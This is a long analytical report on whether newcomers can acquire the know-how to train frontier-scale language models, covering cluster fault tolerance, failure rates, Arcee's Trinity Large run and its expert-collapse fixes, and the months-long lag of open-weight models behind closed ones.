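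Salpekar and colleagues at Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines, but finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and the engineers worked out which server held them. Meta now also runs the same short training job on individual servers. It fixes the order of the data and switches off software features that make results vary slightly between runs, so healthy servers produce identical checkpoints and any server whose checkpoint differs is suspect. This method is easy to copy, but it can miss a fault that appears only with the data or operating conditions of the real run.

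Checking during the run avoids that problem. Large runs usually train many identical copies of the model on different data, and *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) uses these copies to check one another. It gives the same small piece of work to equivalent accelerators in each copy and treats any that disagree with the majority as suspect. Llama 3's largest run had 128 copies, which is more than enough for a majority vote. *SCOUT* also marks a checkpoint as safe only after these comparisons find no errors. The software is open source and works with PyTorch, TorchTitan, Megatron-Core and DeepSpeed without changes to their code. It dates from August 2026, so there has been little time to test it on large clusters.

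*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteDance's own system for this purpose and lessons from 35 million accelerator-hours. An alternative that takes less computation is to repeat any training step whose update looks harmful. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this works on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. This method would not catch damage that hardly shows at first, like the attention faults Xia and colleagues describe.

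### What a new team can copy

The table sorts these practices by how a team without experience of large clusters could acquire them.

| Practice | How a new team can get it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the checkpoint interval | Published and copyable | Its own failure rate and saving time |
| Heartbeats, self-tests and spare machines | Published and copyable | Software to connect them |
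| Removing suspect groups, undoing code changes, group tests | Published and copyable | Software to automate the steps |
| Tracing hangs through wait-for graphs | Published and copyable | Its own version of the tool |
| Saving checkpoints in the background | Built into open software | Storage that is fast enough |
| Comparing copies of the model to find corruption | Built into open software | Evidence that it works at scale |
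| Deciding when an alarm justifies removing a machine | Learned only on a large cluster | Records of past false alarms |
| Recognising faults that nobody has described | Learned only on a large cluster | Engineers who have diagnosed similar ones |

Copying a published method can still take a lot of work. The main parts of ByteRobust contain about 40,000 lines of code, and a team would have to write its own version from the description. It would also need failures to test the software on, and a cluster of a few hundred accelerators produces few of them. Meta's tests suggest that a team could instead cause faults deliberately on a small cluster. This would let engineers practice handling hangs and crashes long before they run a large job, but only with the kinds of fault they already know to imitate.

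New hardware also makes some old experience less useful. Wan and colleagues found that diagnostic tools lag behind each new generation of accelerators, and that removing suspect machines without a diagnosis is most valuable in the early months of a new cluster. The tools can also cause faults. In one ByteDance run, a diagnostic program slowed training by removing a setting that fixed the accelerators' clock speed.

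## Failure records from 500 to 100,000 accelerators

Larger clusters fail more often, so a raw count of failures is a poor guide to how well a team runs its machines. Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day are a fairer measure. The table shows four published records on this scale, assuming eight accelerators per server.

| Run | Servers | Interruptions | Per 1,000 servers per day | Average gap |
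|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's cluster for Solar Open, 504 accelerators | 63 | 17 in 55 days | 4.9 | 78 hours |
| Meta's Llama 3, up to 16,384 accelerators | 2,048 | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| A later Meta job, about 32,000 accelerators | About 4,000 | 678 in all | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
| Meta at about 100,000 accelerators | About 12,500 | One every 18 minutes | 6.4 | 18 minutes |

The first row comes from *From Detection to Recovery*, which also quotes Meta's count for Llama 3. The last two rows come from Salpekar and colleagues. Llama 3 had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or 7.8 a day. With 2,048 servers, that is 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers.

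These teams counted different things. Lablup counted failures anywhere in its cluster, including three spare servers, and some of its events were slowdowns that may not have stopped the run. Without the five events it files under "others", its rate falls to 3.5. With so few events, chance could have put the rate between about 3 and 8. The Llama 3 figure covers only unexpected interruptions. *R2CC* (2025), which describes communication software that keeps working through network failures, gives 466 interruptions for the same run. The extra 47 were probably planned stops, and including them raises the rate to 4.2. Meta used "up to" 16,384 accelerators, so the rate per server was higher if the run often used fewer.

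The table omits other published counts because they lack a cluster size. Deng and colleagues cite a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites 44,184 failures at ByteDance in three months. Those must come from many jobs, because a single run with that many failures would have stopped about 490 times a day. ByteDance's MegaScale run would score roughly 2 to 3 if its 100 or so restarts occurred over four to six weeks.

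### How Meta's failure rate fell

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, since both records come from Meta. The rate per server fell by about 40% between them. The share of time spent on effective training rose from over 90% to between 95% and 97%, even though the cluster doubled in size.

Salpekar and colleagues report that the accelerators' own memory was the most common cause of interruptions to the 32,000-accelerator job (155), followed by devices attached to the servers' internal links (122). Faulty computation on the accelerators used to be the top cause, but it dropped to fourth place (50) after Meta fixed specific faults and began removing malfunctioning chips more quickly. Device faults had been negligible until a firmware bug began to lock storage drives.

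Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The rows of their table that clearly describe hardware faults add up to only 65%, so the 78% must also include some ambiguous rows, such as reboots or host maintenance. Either way, much of the improvement came from knowing which parts of a particular generation of machines tend to break. Some of that knowledge reaches other customers through firmware updates, but the rest, such as when to stop using a suspect chip, stays with the operators.

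Numerical errors, including silent data corruption, did not follow the downward trend. Meta attributed six interruptions during the 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, according to Tyagi and colleagues, and 37 in the larger job to numerical faults of any kind. That is more than twice the earlier rate per server, though the second category is broader and Meta may also have become better at noticing such errors. But these faults are the slowest to trace, so the work left for experts did not shrink as fast as the overall failure rate. Google estimated one corruption event every week or two while training Gemini, which is one of the few public failure figures for its TPU chips.

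A few machines cause a large share of the problems. Meta's numerical faults came from seven of about 4,000 servers. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

Slow repairs also matter less on small clusters. After a failure, Lablup's software tried to restart the job about every 11 minutes and eventually succeeded in 4 of 12 cases. The median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand. With 78 hours between failures, downtime from even the slower method takes up only about 4% of the time. A team can therefore train a good model on 500 accelerators without learning to recover quickly, but a cluster that fails every 18 minutes would never get running again at that pace.

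### The jump at 100,000

If the rate of 2.3 had held, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would fail about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes, so the rate per server nearly tripled. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in their introduction but later describe it as production data, and they do not explain the increase.

The network is probably a source of additional failures, because a cluster of this size spans several buildings and needs more switches and longer cables. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that network links alone would stop a job on 100,000 accelerators within half an hour, assuming that each link fails once in five years. That assumption looks too pessimistic. On 32,000 accelerators it would produce about 18 link failures a day, but Meta recorded one interruption from switches or cables roughly every two days.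 Borrill cites a rate of 0.057% of links per month at Alibaba, which would mean one failure every 13 hours in a cluster with 100,000 links.

A new cluster may also contain many defective servers that its operators have not yet found, and some of its software has never run at that size. Both explanations are guesses, but if either is right, the rate should fall as Meta gains experience, as it did on the smaller cluster.

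Recovery also gets slower as clusters grow. Reconnecting the accelerators took 17 seconds on a cluster of 16,000 and about 200 seconds on one of 98,000, even with Meta's improved software. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. In total, a restart took up to ten minutes, which leaves eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. The real share would be lower, because this calculation excludes work repeated after a restart.

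The case for a new method depends heavily on the unexplained failure rate. If a failure occurred every 50 minutes, the same ten-minute restart would leave 80% effective training time, which is what Meta claims for its new method with a failure every 18 minutes.

### Groups that fail and rejoin separately

Meta's method, FT-HSDP, uses the identical copies of the model that large runs already train. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 accelerators into 12 groups of 8,192, spread over four buildings. Each group holds a complete copy of the model. At the end of every step, the groups add up their gradients and make the same update to their weights. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 continue with slightly less data per step.

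The standard communication software fixes the list of participants when a run starts, so removing a group meant rebuilding every connection. Meta wrote its own version of the operation that adds up gradients, in which the servers' CPUs keep track of which groups are present and the accelerators move the data.

The other problem was letting a repaired group rejoin without making the rest wait. Suppose a group stops at step 96 and returns when the others are about to train step 100. While they train, it copies the model's state at the end of step 99 from a healthy group. At the end of step 100, it contributes a gradient of zeros, which does not change the total, so all 12 groups make the same update and begin step 101 with identical weights.

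Meta tested this once at full scale, by deliberately shutting down one group. Salpekar and colleagues put the total delay at three minutes. In every 18 minutes, the cluster would then stand still for three, run with 11 of its 12 groups for seven while the failed group recovers, and run at full strength for eight:

(7 × 11/12 + 8) / 18 = 80%

The 80% is calculated rather than measured over a real run, and the three minutes it assumes look optimistic. In Meta's test, training lost about three minutes to the shutdown and another 100 seconds to the group's return, nearly five minutes in all. Meta traced 90 seconds of this to a bug and a power-control feature and has fixes for both, but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured delays, the same calculation gives about 72%.

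The effect on the finished model is also uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues could check it only on 256 accelerators, with models of three billion active weights. Even when they removed three groups at once for thousands of steps, the models were as good as those trained without failures. They acknowledge that this result may not hold at full scale, but say almost no company could afford to repeat full-scale runs for comparison. Even Meta was waiting for 100,000 accelerators to become available again.

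That makes an emulator built by Meta's engineers important for the know-how barrier. It runs the training software on ordinary processors, skips the arithmetic and imitates the network. The engineers used it to find that the step in which groups agree on who is present would take nine seconds with 100,000 accelerators. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the accelerators arrived, and the real cluster then matched the prediction. A team without a large cluster could find some of its faults in the same way, but not those in the hardware or in code that runs on the accelerators.

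### Letting the groups drift apart

The groups in Meta's method still synchronize after every step, so a failure briefly stops all of them. Google researchers removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) by dividing the chips into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others.

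The copies drift apart, so a separate program on ordinary processors regularly synchronizes them. It divides the weights into 24 pieces and updates one per step, so each piece is updated every 24 steps. For each piece, it collects the current values from whichever learners are available and combines the changes they have made since the last update. Learners that have processed more data count for more. Each learner then replaces its own values with the result. If a learner fails, the program leaves it out until it returns.

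Douillard and colleagues simulated failures on clusters much larger than the ones they used. The table shows the share of each cluster's time that went into useful work.

| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Training that continues with fewer chips | Eight separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |

In the simulations, each chip fails once a year. With eight chips per server, that is 22 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, more than three times Meta's worst figure. In the smaller simulation, a chip fails every three and a half minutes, yet ordinary training does far better than Meta's 44%, mainly because the simulated system reorganises itself in tens of seconds, while Meta needed ten minutes. The advantage of separate learners is plausible, but the percentages depend on how quickly a real system can recover.

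The researchers ran real training, but only on around a thousand chips and with models of up to nine billion weights. These models scored about as well on tests as those trained in the ordinary way. It is not publicly known whether copies of a model with hundreds of billions of weights can drift apart just as safely. The system also relies on Pathways, Google's own software for coordinating chips, so an outside team would have to replace it.

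### Growth and publication

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, measures data centres by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site's computing power grows 3.3-fold per year, doubling every seven months, although the data also fit rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. At 3.3-fold per year, the sixfold increase from Llama 3's cluster to Meta's 98,304 accelerators takes about 18 months.

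The number of machines that can fail grows more slowly than this, because a newer chip counts as several H100s. A data centre is also not necessarily one training cluster. The most recent ranking, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), listed Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. The estimates are often off by up to 40%, so the order is uncertain.

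Some of the methods for the new scale did become public. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication software that Meta built for Llama 4, which made training startup up to 11 times faster on 96,000 accelerators. Meta released the code, including the operation that lets groups drop out and return. Others have published ways to survive a broken network link. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library in Large-scale GPU Training* (2025) describes software that switches to a backup connection. Heavy losses on a cluster of 24,000 accelerators prompted that work.

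Meta released its code 14 months after the first site reached the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and published its account of FT-HSDP three months later. By then the largest site had nearly five times that computing power. Public knowledge of how to run big clusters is therefore advancing quickly, but it remains more than a year behind the leaders, and probably further behind for the largest runs. A team with 16,000 or 32,000 accelerators can now copy most of what it needs, but a team building the next record cluster can't. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, which may give outsiders time to narrow the gap.

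Nearly all of this evidence comes from Meta, ByteDance and Google, which measured their own systems and chose what to publish. Google wrote in its Gemini 2.5 report that its training system continues with fewer chips after a local failure, but Salpekar and colleagues note that it gave no further details. None of these records comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceXAI, whose clusters are among the largest, or from a full-length run on more than 100,000 accelerators.

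## New teams that set out to train large models

Nearly all the failure records come from companies that had trained large models for years. A team training its first one tests the know-how barrier more directly. If public documents and software can now replace much of the established laboratories' experience, small teams with ordinary budgets should succeed more often, and sooner, than they used to. The evidence is messier than an experiment's because new teams hire experienced people, pay others for help and rarely announce their failures.

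The American company Arcee AI has given the fullest account of a small team's attempt. Mark McQuade, who had worked at Hugging Face, founded it in 2023 with two partners and had no plan to train models from scratch, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Arcee used a cluster of 64 accelerators to adapt Meta's Llama and other open-weight models for business customers. By mid-2025 Meta seemed to be losing interest in Llama, the best open-weight models were Chinese, and many of Arcee's American customers did not want Chinese models. In July 2025 Arcee released a small model of its own, with 4.5 billion weights, and immediately started work on Trinity Large, which is almost ninety times larger and was released in January 2026.

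### How Arcee prepared

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee pretrained it on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 accelerators. DeepSeek used the same number of chips for V3, but of a much older type.

Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, describes the company's preparation in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview by Nathan Lambert. Arcee could not afford to test every choice, so it spent about two months looking for published methods that another laboratory had already used or that came with convincing tests. For example, it chose the Muon optimiser because Moonshot AI had just trained Kimi K2 with it, even though nobody had published a comparison with the older Adam optimiser at that size. Arcee took the design of its experts from DeepSeek and built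 its training software starting from TorchTitan. It also rehearsed by training two smaller models, Trinity Nano with 6 billion weights and Trinity Mini with 26 billion, each for 30 to 45 days on 512 accelerators.

Arcee relied on reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI instead of doing much of the research itself. Those companies had already paid for the experiments, and Arcee learned from their reports which designs were safe to adopt.

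Thirteen of Arcee's roughly 30 employees worked on Trinity Large every day, with a lot of outside help. Prime Intellect managed the cluster, and DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues' *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists seven Prime Intellect employees as authors and credits 30 people from DatologyAI. Trinity Large therefore suggests that a newcomer can now hire specialist firms for the parts it doesn't know, but it is weak evidence that thirteen people can learn everything a large run requires.

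Arcee puts its total cost at $20 million, which covers computing, salaries, data and storage for four models over six months. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* and other press accounts mistakenly give this as the cost of the 33-day run. That run used about 1.6 million accelerator-hours, which would cost $3.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, or $8.1 million at $5 an hour, so it probably accounted for less than half of the total.

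Training the models was still risky for Arcee. McQuade says that the company committed 65% to 70% of its capital to them, while The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports about half. The share would be 40% if Arcee had raised $50 million, as Mint reports. Arcee also largely stopped working for customers, because the same few researchers would have had to do both jobs.

### How the experts collapsed

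The first ten days on the big cluster went badly. Each run started well, with graphs like those of Nano and Mini. After about a trillion tokens, the router sent more and more tokens to some experts while others fell out of use, and the model stopped improving. At the average speed of the final run, a trillion tokens takes about two days, so ten days was enough time for roughly five such attempts.

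Arcee saw no sign of this collapse in its rehearsals. Trinity Mini activates 8 of its 128 experts for each token, or one in 16, while Trinity Large activates 4 of 256, or one in 64. Atkins attributes part of the problem to this sparsity. The collapse supports the argument that larger runs bring new problems, although Arcee had changed the model's design as well as its size.

Sirovatka and colleagues first lowered the learning rate, stopped shrinking certain weights during training, and increased a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero. Each change helped for a while, and then the experts collapsed again. With the rented cluster running and little time left, the team made six changes at once.

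| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A new rule for adjusting the experts' biases | Arcee's own idea, tested briefly at very small scale |
| 16-bit numbers in place of 8-bit ones in parts of the calculation | A return to the older, safer format |
| A small penalty on large raw scores for the next token | Earlier publications, including Ai2's |
| A small penalty for uneven loads within a text | The reports of DeepSeek, GLM-4.5 and Xiaomi |
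| Six ordinary layers before the first layer of experts, up from three | An adjustment to Arcee's own design |
| Preventing the model from using one document to predict the next | An adjustment to how Arcee fed in the text |

The new rule for the biases replaces the one that DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek's rule moves every expert's bias by the same fixed amount, whether the expert has 1% too many tokens or twice its share. The biases can therefore never settle, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this constant jitter destabilised the run. Their rule first works out how far each expert is from the average load:

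*v* = (average load − the expert's load) / average load

It then changes the expert's bias by

0.0005 × tanh(2*v*)

The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so corrections grow with the imbalance but only up to a limit. An expert with 1% too many tokens has *v* = −0.01, and its bias falls by 0.00001. An expert with twice its share of tokens has *v* = −1, and its bias falls by 0.00048, almost fifty times as much. The rule also blends each correction with earlier ones to smooth out noise. In an early test without the tanh limit, the experts balanced quickly but became unstable later in training.

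With all six changes in place, the experts stayed balanced, and the error fell without spikes for the rest of the run. Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time to test the changes separately, so nobody knows which ones mattered. The Decoder presents the old balancing rule as the root cause, but the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis.

At least one of the six had no effect at first. A bug set the penalty on large raw scores to zero, so the penalty cannot have stopped the early collapses. The scores kept growing later in the run, and Arcee switched the penalty on partway through, a step it took from Marin's public records. It had to use a hundredth of the planned strength because stronger settings destabilized the model.

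The penalty for uneven loads was already public, but Arcee began without it and had to add it after the collapses. Upstage also found that biases alone were not enough. Teams can easily pick up this kind of knowledge from each other once someone knows which sentence of a long report matters.

The ten days used about half a million accelerator-hours, which would cost between $1 million and $2.5 million at the same two prices. That is roughly what Arcee's lack of knowledge about balancing experts cost, and a team with $20 million could afford it once or twice.

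Arcee also had hardware trouble because the B300 was new and few teams had used it for a large run. Accelerators failed repeatedly until firmware updates reduced the problem, and the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Early test versions of PyTorch did not fully support the chip and later ones ran slowly, so the engineers did a binary search through the releases to find one that worked. None of this required deep expertise, but it took more patience than most plans allow for.

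Before the last phase of pretraining, Sirovatka and colleagues changed how the software loads text. Their original method spread each long document over consecutive training steps, which skewed those steps towards a single subject. The new method keeps thousands of documents open on each accelerator and takes the next piece from one chosen at random. The gap between the worst batch and the average batch shrank more than fourfold, but the mix of data changed at the same time, so the new method may not account for all of the improvement. A team with more time would have saved such a change for its next model.

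### What Trinity Large could do

Atkins says that because the project would take six months, Arcee could not aim to be competitive with the models that existed when it started designing. It therefore set a modest target, the base model of GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released in July 2025. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Arcee's model achieved competitive scores with about 40% as many active weights.

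Arcee spent most of its cluster time on pretraining. The first public version, a preview, had only light post-training, with 20 billion tokens of examples according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview*, and scored 24% on the 2025 AIME. A reasoning version built from the same pretrained model scored 96.3% after more post-training, so a base model's scores are a poor guide to what a team can eventually get out of it.

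The reasoning version came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on PinchBench, an agent test, scoring 91.9 against 93.3. It trailed by more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (76.3 against 89.2), and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (83.4 against 89.1). Arcee's numbers come from its own model card. Mint reported later in 2026 that the model trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's on many leading tests.

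### Newcomers with more money

Mira Murati, formerly a senior executive at OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had released any product. Nvidia was among the investors, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) mentions a reported cloud deal with Google worth billions. In July 2026 the company released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active, which it had trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

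Thinking Machines says that the design of Inkling's experts largely follows DeepSeek-V3 and that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Inkling scored 29.7%, close to the 29.4% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 but well below the 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Inkling and Kimi K2.5 were also within a point of each other on GPQA-Diamond, though Inkling was clearly ahead on a test of command-line work. Raschka warns in *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* that small gaps mean little because some of the scores come from outside reports and others from the company's own test software.

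Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of active weights. By that measure, the new teams' runs differ enormously in size.

| Model | Tokens | Active weights | Arithmetic, with V3 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 1.0 |
| Trinity Large, 2026 | 17 trillion | 13 billion | 0.4 |
| Marin 535B, 2026 | 18 trillion | 23 billion | 0.8 |
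| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 3.0 |
| Inkling, 2026 | 45 trillion | 41 billion | 3.4 |

Arcee spent $20 million, but its run used well under half the computation of one DeepSeek had finished a year earlier. Training Inkling took slightly more computation than training V4-Pro, yet V4-Pro scored higher on all but one of the reasoning and coding tests in Thinking Machines' own comparison, mostly by small margins. Some of Inkling's training tokens were images and sound, which do little for coding. The rest of the difference may come from know-how, since DeepSeek had already trained several generations of large models and Thinking Machines had trained none.

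Other new teams have produced less so far. Poolside, the developer of the Laguna models, released Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026. Reflection AI had raised more than $2 billion but had not yet released its first open model when Mint described it. Nvidia invested heavily in both companies. Reflection AI's funding doesn't establish whether the company is late, careful or in difficulty.

Xiaomi, better known for its phones, is a different kind of newcomer because it is a large company that can pay for a model out of its other business. It released its first MiMo model, with seven billion weights, in April 2025. Less than a year later, Arcee cited Xiaomi's work on a large mixture-of-experts model as one of its sources for the penalty on uneven loads across experts.

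### Trouble despite ample means

Money and experience do not guarantee a good model. Meta had experience with very large clusters, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, was poorly received, and Meta postponed the largest version. Lambert recalled in the Interconnects interview that Llama's disappearance had become a running joke by that summer. Meta reorganised its AI research under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and made expensive offers to researchers elsewhere. It did not release its next major model, Muse Spark, until April 2026.

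Meta knew how to keep a large cluster running, since other companies now copy its methods. Llama 4's problems probably came from the data, the design, the post-training or the way the company made decisions, and outsiders cannot tell which. Meta took a year to recover, which suggests that know-how in these areas is slow to rebuild even for a company that can hire almost anyone. Arcee mostly borrowed this know-how, but Meta could not simply copy a six-month-old recipe because it was trying to catch the leaders.

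In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips but had not completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. According to the newspaper, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. DeepSeek has not published its own account.

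If the report is right, an expert team lost much of its advantage when it changed chips. That fits with how DeepSeek's engineers had tuned the V3 recipe to the H800. Export controls can therefore raise the know-how barrier as well as limit chip supply, because a team that cannot buy the hardware it knows must relearn some of its skills. The Ascend chips or their software may also have been at fault, and those problems would be fixed with time. *SLAI T-Rex* later used Ascend chips, but only for post-training.

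### Why successes are hard to interpret

New teams in 2026 can train on text written by good models, which earlier teams could not do. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the pool from which Arcee drew its 17 trillion, most of them by rewriting web pages, for instance into questions and answers. Arcee also used instructions written by stronger models in post-training. Thinking Machines started Inkling's post-training with examples from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, though most of the computing in that stage went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The similarity between Inkling's scores and Kimi K2.5's may be partly due to this distillation or may be a coincidence. Either way, newcomers owe part of their success to the developers of the models they learned from.

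Newcomers also publish selectively. In *Inkling*, the software developer Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he expected from American laboratories, and the document on training data almost empty. Arcee is unusually candid about failure, and its report lists six fixes it needed because its first runs collapsed. When companies describe only their finished recipe, later teams can end up repeating the same collapses.

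Failed projects leave even less evidence behind. Arcee could not afford many retries, and if the six changes had not worked, it would probably have released a smaller model or none, with no technical report explaining why. Other projects never started. McQuade says he spoke to almost every venture fund that writes about open models on X and met mostly scepticism. The surviving cases are the teams that convinced investors, got their chips and finished a run.

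A rise in the number of successful newcomers doesn't show that each newcomer is more likely to succeed, because more teams may be trying. Suppose eight small teams try in one year and two succeed, and two years later forty try and ten succeed. There are five times as many successes, but the success rate is still one in four. Cheaper chips or eager investors could produce the same increase without any change in know-how. A count of attempts would settle the question, but almost nobody keeps one. Marin comes closest to a fair test because it announced its 535-billion-weight run and its predictions at the start, so a failure would have been public.

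The evidence on speed is a little stronger. In November 2025 Lambert wrote, as quoted on Willison's blog, that some laboratories with top scores had started work on their own models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models. Arcee also took six months, and matched a base model that was six months old. Inkling came out about six months after Kimi K2.5. Three figures are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a capable new team tends to land close behind the open models of six months earlier.

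Reaching the closed frontier has taken far more resources. Among the newer companies, Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, has come closest. AI startups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook figures cited by Mint, and nearly two-thirds of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. xAI also has the Colossus 2 data centre, so its record is very weak evidence of what a team with $20 million could do. Thinking Machines had a hundred times Arcee's budget, yet *Inkling-NVFP4*, a model card for a version of its Inkling model, reports that the model was "materially below frontier capabilities" in the company's tests of whether it could act dangerously on its own.

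## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Only a few teams have described their first large training run, but dozens of developers have released open-weight models since 2023, enough to track the gap between open and closed models over time. Researchers usually measure this gap as a lag, the number of months between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model that performs as well. Published lags range from about two to ten months, mostly because researchers define equal performance differently.

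### The lag on a general index

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, it found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026.

For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which it would have matched the best model of any kind. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results and counts the open-weight model as a match if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the resamples.

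This rule favors open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 probably counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag would be six months.

The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

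Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. But *How far behind are open models?* describes a bias that exaggerates the gap. The paper measures how long an open model takes to pass a score that a closed model has already passed, such as the 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. The first model to pass a given score has often had some luck, and testers usually run more closed models, so closed models have more chances to be lucky.

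Mozilla instead compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which METR, a research organisation, measures by how long the same tasks take skilled people. From METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, with the best closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. It also found that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and a small error in either rate would change that forecast a lot.

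### Tests that developers have not seen

Government institutes have built their own tests, some of them private. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

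The gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months, from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI warns that this narrowing does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a longer lag for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability *a* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each task so that

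probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

CAISI then converts ability into points, with a 400-point lead meaning ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

By this measure V4-Pro was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, it appeared only two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests, which included private ones, before it saw the results. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although the two models were about level on DeepSeek's tests.

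In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

Newer figures for the lag are no lower. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months on hacking tasks in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

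| Who measured | What they tested | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Up to September 2026 | 4.4 |
| CAISI | Five subjects, some tests private | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | Four subjects, some tests private | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
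| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
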